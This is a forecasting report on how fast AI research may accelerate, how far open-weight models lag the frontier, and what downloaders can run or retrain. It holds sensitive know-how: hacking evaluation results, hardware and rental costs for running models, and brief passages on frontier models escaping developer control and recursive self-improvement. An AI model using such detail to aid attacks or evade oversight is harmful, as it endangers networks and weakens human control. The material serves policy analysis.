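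METR's estimate has several weaknesses. The index consists of well-specified tasks that are easy to grade, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. However, METR gave little weight to its most dramatic evidence, informal polls in which staff said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR's uncertainty range was 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

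A doubled pace is still far from a fast takeoff. Whether it leads to one depends on what happens when AI does most of the research.

### The feedback loop

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the supply of computers stays fixed. Let *S* be the level of software, measured by what a given amount of computing can accomplish. Better software lets the same computers run more or better AI researchers, so research effort grows in proportion to *S*. Let *E* be the total research effort so far, and *r* the number of times *S* doubles each time *E* doubles, so that *S* grows as *E*^*r*.

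To double *S*, the researchers have to multiply *E* by 2^(1/*r*). They add to *E* at a rate proportional to *S*, and therefore to *E*^*r*. The time for one doubling is then proportional to *E*/*E*^*r*, which is *E*^(1 − *r*). Since each doubling begins with *E* larger by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), it takes

(2^(1/*r*))^(1 − *r*) = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before.

If *r* is greater than 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. If *r* is less than 1, the growing AI workforce can't make up for how quickly discoveries get harder, and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time, which is ordinary exponential growth. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

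| *r* | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 1.6 months | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2.5 months | 25 months |
| 1 | the same time | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 13 months | 18 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. The formula must fail at some point, because at *r* = 1.5 it gives infinitely many doublings within 19 months, and no computer can be infinitely efficient. *r* would probably fall before then, as the easier improvements ran out.

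In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a central estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Estimates from the history of particular kinds of software also fall on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision, though it's unclear how well either estimate applies to training language models. On these figures, a self-sustaining acceleration is somewhat more likely than not once AI does all the research, but the estimates are too uncertain to justify confidence.

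### What could keep progress slow

The loop assumes that research needs only researchers. If research also needs experiments, and the computing power for them is fixed, adding AI researchers helps less. With Kwa's weight of 0.55 on labour, effort grows as *S*^0.55, and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.55) times as long as the last. At *r* = 1.5 this factor is 1.08, so the doublings get slightly longer instead of much shorter. They would get shorter only if *r* were above about 1.8.

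Under that assumption, the central published estimate of *r* would not produce an explosion. But better software can reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which would ease the constraint somewhat, and companies keep buying chips. Kwa says that computing power is tripling each year, which at his weights is enough to raise research input 1.6-fold a year without better AI. Progress could therefore remain fast, though it would depend on factories and power stations as well as software.

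A METR experiment suggests that improvements become hard to find. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two over 82 recorded steps. METR gave six AI models a version that people had already heavily optimised and let each spend up to $10,000 on improving it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made it only about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster, respectively. By METR's very uncertain estimate, each 1 per cent improvement had previously taken roughly $2,500 of human labour, and people were better value than any of the models at budgets above about $3,300.

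This looks very different from the 52-fold speedup in Anthropic's test, likely because people had already found the easy improvements in the speedrun but not in Anthropic's test. Frontier training methods are probably more like the speedrun, since well-paid teams have worked on them for years. Still, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had achieved nothing in the speedrun experiment, so newer models are doing better than older ones even on this hard test.

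The need for human review also limits how much AI can speed up its own development. At Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code. If review made up a tenth of the original work and could not go faster, it would cap the overall speedup at tenfold. Claude now also reviews every proposed change. Anthropic calculated that Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which is useful but far too few to replace human reviewers. A company under pressure might drop human review anyway, which would remove the delay but reduce human control.

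Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do and how quickly it improves. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, where real work is much messier than METR's tasks and AI completes much shorter pieces of it. He says the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than influential forecasts implied. METR agrees that its tasks are unusually tidy, and has found that agents do worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

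In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. If choosing what to research is open-ended, AI could become superb at running experiments and writing code while the pace of research still depends on people. They take the automation of AI research seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think changes in people and organisations will mostly determine how fast AI affects society.

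That last point is less reassuring about misuse than about the economy. A hospital may need years to reorganise around a new model, but a criminal who wants to break into its network does not have to wait for that. Hacking results are also among the easiest to verify, since the attacker either gets in or does not. The chasm could therefore delay a general takeoff while dangerous abilities in particular fields still arrived quickly.

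*METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after METR's revision, gave a different reason to expect progress to slow. It attributed much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Companies could increase this training very quickly while it used a small part of their computing power, but not once it used a large part. The essay's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's findings at Anthropic so far suggest otherwise. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would be serious bottlenecks in the next twelve months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about this several times during the investigation.

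### How to recognise a takeoff

Fast exponential growth and the start of a takeoff can look almost the same. As an illustration, if time horizons double whenever software does and the first doubling takes four months, steady growth would multiply the horizon by 8 within a year, while a takeoff with *r* = 1.5 would multiply it by about 16. That is a twofold difference, and METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone spanned a factor of 13. A year of such measurements might not be enough to tell the two apart, and by then the takeoff would be more than half over.

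Several measurements together would be more informative than time horizons by themselves.

| Evidence | Steady exponential growth | Takeoff under way |
|---|---|---|
| Successive doubling times | Roughly constant, with occasional jumps | Shorter each time |
| Cause of faster progress | More computing power or staff, or a single new method | Continues without unusual growth in computing power or staff |
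| Research that AI completes alone | Levels off, with people still choosing and checking | Approaches all of it, including the checking |
| Messy, open-ended work | Falls further behind benchmarks | Catches up with them |

METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which speeds up until it reaches infinity at a finite date. Most of the evidence for acceleration is more recent. METR's report on Anthropic supports the view that AI is now causing some of the speedup. METR understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to model training entirely by itself, but staff described signs that this might change soon. Naam's data suggest that AI's performance on messy work is still falling behind.

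Most of this evidence is inside the companies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors), thezvi writes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. The continued acceleration appears only when METR includes internal models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. People who lack access to such data when deciding whether to publish weights could learn of a takeoff months after it began.

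## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models, and what would a takeoff do to the gap?

In late 2026, the best open-weight models are roughly two to seven months behind the best publicly released closed models. This lag is the time between an ability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight one. The capability gap is how much better the best closed model is than the best open-weight one on the same day. When progress speeds up, models improve much more in a few months, so a fast takeoff could make the capability gap very large even if the lag stayed the same.

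### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates how much earlier the best closed model reached the level of the best open-weight one. In October 2025 it estimated that this lag had averaged 3.5 months since the start of 2023, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3. In May 2026 it put the lag for the year so far at four months, which is well within the uncertainty of the earlier estimate.

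The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Because scores are noisy, Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open-weight model must score higher outright, the lag for 2026 rises from four months to six. The choice of method mattered even more for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. That year, Epoch AI calculated that the model had matched the first GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release, and estimated the general lag at about a year, according to TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking*. On Epoch AI's later index, the same Llama model was level with the best closed model of its day.

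The measured lag also depends on the date, because it grows by a day every day until the next open release. The engineer Sebastian Raschka counts back from the day a developer publishes a model's weights to an earlier closed model that scored as well on a fixed version of a general index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that most leading open-weight models were two to six months behind at release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, but by then it was 93 days behind.

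AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), test individual models themselves. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results for specific abilities.

| Source and date | What the models were good at | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
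| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Several fields combined | 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Long software tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |
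| HeadTopics, December 2026 | A general index | 3 months |

The shorter lags come mostly from general benchmarks and short tasks. Epoch AI warns that its general figures may understate the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. A plausible reason for the weaker results is that the models' developers optimise harder for public tests.

The figures also describe models running in data centres. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score on the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match the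 frontier within a year. A company or government may therefore be four months behind the frontier while a person working at home is closer to a year behind.

### Hacking

Hacking is the dangerous ability that researchers have compared most carefully. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, on 70 tasks that each require a specific skill. GLM-5.2 did as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. It got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, on the 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview had completed in six of ten attempts. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used few networks and did not show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on hacking, but called it "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed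 American models.

In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. They found it better than GLM-5.2 but well short of the frontier (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On the 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

They also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. A model gets partial credit for intermediate stages. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives an average of 76 per cent for the top American models. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.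 The best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 reached it on none.

Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Networks with active defenders would be harder to attack, but an attacker who can keep trying may not need better odds than one in ten. An average score can fail to show this.

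Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, the model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) reports that when Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, it carried out complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April. By that measure, an open-weight model had almost matched a restricted closed one after four months.

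GLM-5.3 appeared further behind on longer operations. The security company Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate tests. In another test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws in open-source code. It reconstructed code from memory in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so some of its apparent skill at finding flaws may be recall. Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the frontier seems a fairer summary than the near-tie on ExploitBench.

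### Is the lag shrinking?

The gap between open-weight models and the frontier has probably shrunk since late 2024, but it shows no clear trend within 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, reports that the gap on one widely used index peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and was 3.4 months in June 2026. AISI put the gap in hacking ability at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and later at 4 to 7 months.

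The capability gap has both narrowed and widened. Mozilla put it at 8 percentage points in January 2024, 0.5 that August, almost zero in February 2025 and 3.3 in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Closed models pulled ahead again when their developers taught them to reason, so it is risky to extrapolate from a period of narrowing. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolated the shrinking lag between closed and open models to zero. On that date, the best open-weight model had 337 points on Raschka's tracker and Claude Fable 5.2 had 368.

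A shorter lag also does not necessarily mean a smaller capability gap. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi writes that open models are fewer months behind, "but the months are denser now". AISI estimates that the time frontier models take to double in hacking capability fell from eight months to 4.7. A lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025 was therefore roughly 0.8 to 1.3 doublings, and a lag of 4 to 7 months in 2026 was roughly 0.9 to 1.5. The two doubling times use different success rates, so the slight increase means little, but these estimates show no sign that the capability gap shrank with the lag.

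### From lag to capability gap

Suppose the frontier doubles every *D* months and open-weight models follow the same path *L* months later. The frontier doubles *L*/*D* times during the lag, so on any given day the best closed model is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*).

Mozilla estimates that *L* is 4.4 months and *D* is 5.5 months for the length of software task a model can complete, which makes the factor about 1.7. If the frontier doubled every month and the lag stayed the same, the factor would be about 21. The table also includes METR's faster trend since 2024, a doubling every 89 days (2.92 months), and a seven-month lag like the one AISI found for long attacks.

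| Frontier doubles every | Capability gap if the lag is 4.4 months | Capability gap if the lag is 7 months | Growth of the best open-weight model in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold | 4.5-fold |
| 2.92 months | 2.8-fold | 5.3-fold | 17-fold |
| 1 month | 21-fold | 128-fold | 4,096-fold |

As the frontier speeds up, open-weight models fall further behind closed ones and also improve faster themselves.

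The formula holds only if the doubling time stays steady for at least as long as the lag, and if open-weight models follow the same path as closed ones. Mozilla's data do not fit the second condition, because open-weight models have a shorter doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That would be surprising, because open-weight developers learn so much from the leaders. The faster growth is more likely to be noise or temporary catching up.

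The factor also depends on the scale. Epoch AI reports that its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. At that rate, a six-month lag is a gap of 7 points, and the gap stays the same as long as the lag does. If the index rose 5.5 times as fast, as a fall in *D* from 5.5 months to 1 month implies, the same lag would be a gap of about 38 points, which is more than the 33 points between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

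Neither scale measures danger directly, because a modest difference in ability can decide whether an attack works. AISI built a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two strongest public models in July 2026, failed to break into it every time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released later that year, succeeded in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). However, a routing mistake made the attack easier than AISI had intended, and nobody was defending the network.

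### Two futures for the followers

In a takeoff, the developers of open-weight models might stay the same number of months behind, or the leading laboratory might pull away because its gains stay in-house. Suppose the frontier has been doubling every 5.5 months, with open-weight models 4.4 months behind, and then starts doubling every month. In the first case, open-weight models stay 4.4 months behind. In the second, they keep doubling every 5.5 months. The table gives all values relative to the frontier on the day the takeoff starts.

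| Months into the takeoff | Best closed model, including internal ones | Best open-weight model, constant lag | Best open-weight model, divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 4.4 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 256 | 12 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 194 | 2.6 |

The two futures are identical for the first 4.4 months, because followers are still catching up on progress the leader made before the takeoff. By the end of that period, anyone can download a model as capable as the best one that existed when the takeoff began. If that model could already help someone build a weapon or bring down a power grid, divergence would limit public access to later capabilities but not to that one.

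Which future is more likely depends partly on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer that is behind can buy access to a closed model and train on its answers without repeating the research behind them. In July 2026 the White House stepped up accusations that Chinese companies were doing this illicitly, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The article adds that model vendors base their objections on their terms of service because it is unclear whether copyright covers weights.

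Distillation is only part of how followers keep up. thezvi thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude but also innovated. He thinks Kimi K3 is closer to the frontier in its post-training, the cheaper stage that shapes a model's skills and behaviour, than in its main training run, which the researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates was about eight months behind. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that Kimi K3's weak results in hacking and mathematics could be signs of distillation. A plausible explanation for hacking is that closed models often refuse such requests, so their outputs contain few examples to learn from.

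If this is right, followers can more easily copy the abilities a leader sells than those it withholds. If a leader kept its best model internal during a takeoff, followers couldn't distill from it. They would then trail the internal frontier by their lag behind public models plus the time the leader held its models back. If capabilities doubled monthly and the lag were 4.4 months, holding models back for three months would raise the capability gap from 21-fold to about 170-fold. None of the published lags include this delay, because they compare open-weight models only with closed models that outsiders can test.

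Unequal computing power also tends to widen the gap. Chinese laboratories have far less of it than American ones, although Interconnects notes that they can put a larger share into training because AI adoption in China started later. Some developers may also choose to stay behind the frontier. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which then scored 81 per cent on the company's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without such measures. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company aims not to release open weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. The model it released is still better at hacking than its predecessor, and other developers don't have to follow the same policy.

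But methods also spread without distillation, because researchers change employers and a rival that knows something is possible can look for its own way to do it. Followers can also use AI to speed up their research, as leaders do. The record so far suggests a roughly constant lag, but it comes from a period when leaders sold access to most of their best models. If they stop, the gap will probably widen somewhat.

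### Would anyone notice the open models?

Well-known takeoff forecasts contain very little about open-weight models. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which superintelligence arrives within about three years, mentions "open source" once, as something activists talk about. Dickson (2025) criticised the scenario in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"*. He argued that if a frontier model of 2027 would be frightening when it escaped its developer's control, models with the same abilities would still be frightening a year later, when anyone could download them and some people would deliberately run them without safeguards. His 2026 follow-up, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, found the same omission in a long essay on AI's dangers by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

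Leopold Aschenbrenner, an earlier forecaster, did explain why he set open models aside. He expected them to fall far behind because the leading laboratories now make most of the algorithmic progress and have stopped publishing it. Dickson replied that the gap appeared to be closing, and it has narrowed further since. But Aschenbrenner's reasoning may apply better to a takeoff than to the years before one.

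Kokotajlo replied to Dickson that a year's lag during an intelligence explosion "is so long that it means irrelevance". A minor laboratory might release the equivalent of an early-2027 model in 2028, he wrote, but by then superintelligent systems would be at work throughout the economy and the military. They would probably detect a terrorist group building a biological weapon, and would be able to limit the damage if they missed it. He said he was not confident of this, and that it depended on the speed of takeoff. It also depends on the lag, which both men assumed was about a year. If the lag were four months, the frontier would have to move three times as fast to leave open-weight models equally far behind in capability.

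Kokotajlo and Dickson could both be right, because they judge open-weight models by different standards. In a fast takeoff, an open-weight model might be so far behind the leader's systems that it has little influence on who builds superintelligence first, yet still give anyone who downloads it abilities that nobody had a year earlier. A widening gap weakens the premise that recipients of published weights can lead, but it does little to reduce the risk of misuse.

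Kokotajlo's reassurance holds only if the leader's systems are both under control and widely used for defence. Yet the main reason to expect the gap to widen is that leaders keep their best models to themselves, which would limit that use. A government might still use a secret model to look for terrorists, but a hospital can't secure its network with a model it can't access.

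## Can people who download a model carry its development further?

People who download a model can develop it further, up to a point. A well-funded company can make a published model much better at one kind of work, and at least one has done this well enough to compete with the leading laboratories. Training a successor that leads overall costs vastly more. Alexander's revised view is that people can use an open model but not improve it. That seems wrong, though it may be nearly true that they can't use one to take the overall lead.

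### Running one copy, and thousands

A large model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the chips' memory. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, and its files take up about 756 GB at one byte per weight, according to *GLM 5.3 FP8*. They fit on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 1,128 GB of memory in total. Spheron, which rents out chips, lists such a server at about $38 an hour.

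Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, stored in a compact format. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a free program for running models, says the model barely fits on a server with eight of the newer B300 chips. Spheron lists such a server at about $82 an hour. The model needs more chips if they are older, and NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* gives a layout with 32 H200s. Since eight B300s are enough for one working copy, the 64 chips in Mozilla's configuration are probably meant for a busy commercial service.

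One copy of a model can do many jobs at once. In a test described in LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), eight chips ran 48 coding sessions in parallel, and each session produced about 11 tokens (word fragments) per second. The table uses Spheron's list prices, but a large buyer would probably pay less.

| What someone runs | Chips | Parallel coding sessions | Rent for a year |
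|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of GLM-5.3 | 8 H200s | not measured | $0.34 million |
| One copy of Kimi K3 | 8 B300s | 48 | $0.72 million |
| 1,000 copies of Kimi K3 | 8,000 B300s | 48,000 | $720 million |
| 10,000 copies of Kimi K3 | 80,000 B300s | 480,000 | $7.2 billion |

Running one copy of GLM-5.3 costs about $920 a day, which a small company, a university department or a prosperous criminal group could afford. Only a large technology company or a government could run a thousand copies. Very few organisations, among them the leading laboratories, could run ten thousand. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says the Colossus 2 data centre has the computing power of a million H100 chips. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so this would be enough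 for roughly 125,000 copies of GLM-5.3.

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement, and Epoch AI lists no newer study. The largest open-weight models don't fit on such a card, which has 32 GB of memory. *GLM-5.3-W4A8* describes one compressed to 372 GB with no measurable loss of accuracy, which would still need a dozen cards.

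Home users therefore depend on much smaller models keeping up. Mozilla found that the best single-chip model was 23 index points below the top, which suggests a wide gap in 2026, but index points do not convert directly into months. The one-year figure is now unconfirmed, and perhaps optimistic. The gap matters less because people can rent a server by the hour. However, unlike using a card at home, renting leaves a payment record and relies on a supplier who can cut them off.

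### Training it further

Training a model takes more memory than running it. For GLM-5.3 at one byte per parameter, Spheron estimates 821 GB to run the model and 3,285 GB to retrain all its weights, which would take three eight-chip servers. Spheron estimates 1,232 GB for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, LMSYS reported a LoRA fine-tuning run on 64 chips that raised the model's score on a 30-problem mathematics competition from 13 to 23 in 12 hours. The run would cost about $8,000 at Spheron's prices. But the test marked any answer longer than 4,096 tokens wrong, so Kimi K3 may largely have learned to write shorter answers. Moonshot and Nvidia also helped prepare the software, and few recipients get that kind of help.

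The software is now public, though, so later users don't have to repeat the work. Anyone with the right server can start Kimi K3 with a single command. Training still takes skilled staff, partly because mistakes can be hard to see. When the LMSYS engineers were preparing Kimi K3 to run faster, they used a slightly wrong formula. Every output looked correct, but the model's internal state drifted.

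Cursor has gone furthest in developing another company's model. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how it turned Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, into a specialised coding model. The team first continued the main training on a large body of code, then used reinforcement learning with tasks and tools that closely imitated real sessions in Cursor's product. To check the first stage, it tried three amounts of extra training on a much smaller model and found that better prediction of code led to better results after reinforcement learning.

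When Cursor trained a model with reinforcement learning, the model's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose. This suggests that the model had learned to solve new problems, whereas some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

Its successor, Composer 2.5, started from the same Moonshot weights. It scored 63.2 per cent on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 64.8 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting and 59.2 for GPT-5.5, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*. An outside index ranked it third among coding agents, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports.

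This modification was expensive. Handy AI says Cursor's training used 85 per cent of the compute budget. If the other 15 per cent was Moonshot's original training, Cursor used more than five times as much computing power as Moonshot had. Cursor also had records of how programmers work, which someone who downloads a model can't easily obtain. It is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the compute, so it seems to have decided that building on another company's model would not take it much further.

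### The gains in GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is much more capable than GLM-5.2, which came about two months earlier. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company states that both models have the same base and that every gain came from post-training.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard academic questions, with tools | 54.7% | 62.5% |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
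| Exploiting flaws, partial credit (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Exploits completed within six hours, of 869 (ExploitGym) | 39 | 130 |

The improvement was largest in turning flaws into working attacks, and Z.ai writes that hacking ability developed faster than it had expected. A published base can therefore support much more capable models than the first one built on it. Someone who tested GLM-5.2 in June and judged its hacking ability tolerable would have learned little about what the same base could do by August.

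An ordinary downloader might not have been able to produce GLM-5.3. Z.ai had trained the base model itself, so it knew what had gone into it, and it already had the data, practice environments and training code from GLM-5.2. The technical report on the series has more than a hundred authors. The model card gives no figure for the computing power used in post-training, so it is hard to say how many others could have afforded it.

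Hugging Face offers some indirect evidence. Its page for GLM-5.3 shows about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and only three fine-tuned ones. The true number of fine-tuned versions may be higher, because people who train a model for private or criminal purposes have no reason to post the result. Still, most of the visible effort has gone into making the model cheaper to run rather than more capable.

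After post-training, GLM-5.3 still scored well below the best closed models on ExploitBench, Fable 5 (78 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol (76.5 per cent). A rival with Z.ai's skills can probably bring a published base model close to the frontier in a chosen field, but there is no example yet of anyone overtaking the frontier overall this way.

### Weights or designs?

A developer can also publish how it designed and trained a model without releasing the weights. Other developers quickly adopt published designs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on more than 17.5 trillion tokens. The model uses a method from Moonshot in 36 of its 48 attention layers, which relate the parts of a text to one another, and another component from DeepSeek. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a 688-billion-parameter model developed under a South Korean government programme.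 That model also combines DeepSeek's and Moonshot's findings.

Anyone who reuses a model's design still has to pay for training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per token for each active parameter. The AliceAI model has 80 billion parameters, but only about 3 billion are active for any one token, so its main training stage took around 3 × 10^23 calculations. On H200 chips running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, that would take about 220,000 chip-hours and cost about $1 million at Spheron's prices. Training Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, on the same amount of text would cost about $36 million. These estimates exclude failed experiments, staff and data, which can easily cost more than the final run.

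Weights are therefore worth far more than a design to a small group, which can use the finished model for a few hundred dollars but can't afford to train one from the design.

A rival near the frontier would gain much more from a new model's design improvements than from the weights of a model weaker than its own. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* card reports that the new model's design uses training compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2's. A company still at Kimi K2's level of efficiency could use the improvements to make a $1 billion training budget go as far as $2.5 billion. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much measured progress may come from a few innovations that help mainly in very large training runs, which only rich developers can attempt. It also suggests that better data may explain much of the rest, and developers usually publish neither the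 data nor the details of how they selected it.

Developers cannot completely separate releasing a model's weights from revealing how they built it. Nobody can run a model without knowing its architecture, so publishing Kimi K3's weights revealed its architecture too. A developer should be more careful with its training methods than its weights if it worries mainly about rivals, and the reverse if it worries about criminals.

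### Chips don't travel as easily

People can download weights in another country within hours, but getting the chips to use them on a large scale takes longer. Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic, argues that China makes too few advanced chips to build more powerful models than the United States unless it gets American chips. He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling. He concedes that distillation gets around part of this limit and can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the frontier. Anthropic competes with these developers and so has an interest in the policy, but the scale of the spending described above supports his view that computing power matters.

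Export controls can limit how many copies a recipient runs and how large a successor it trains, but they do very little to stop someone from running one copy. The compressed GLM-5.3 runs on eight H20s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to satisfy earlier American export rules, and vLLM's *Kimi K3* links to a version of that model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Controls are therefore more useful for keeping a recipient from taking the lead than for preventing misuse.

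Export controls also affect the companies that publish models. Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so a shortage of chips in China limits what anyone can download. But the recipients with the most computing power are mostly American. A release may affect development most when an American company builds on Chinese weights, as Cursor did with Moonshot's, and export controls on China do not restrict this.

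### If the model can do the research

A recipient who lacks skilled staff might use the downloaded model to do the research instead. Open-weight models are already close to closed ones on narrow research tasks. In Moonshot's tests, Kimi K3 scored 48.3 on a set of machine-learning research problems, compared with 49.9 for Claude Fable 5. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well an AI agent can improve another model by post-training it, Kimi K3 scored 36.6 and Fable 5 scored 41.4. Z.ai reports 39.8 for GLM-5.3 on slightly different hardware. None of these models can yet replace a laboratory's researchers, but if a published model could, a lack of skilled staff would no longer hold recipients back.

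The shortage of computing power would remain. Suppose a recipient starts with the same software as the leader but a tenth of the computing power. It can run only a tenth as many AI researchers and experiments, so every step takes ten times as long. The pace also depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is 1.5, the ten doublings that take the leader 17 months would take the recipient about 14 years. A higher *r* speeds up both, but the recipient still takes ten times as long.

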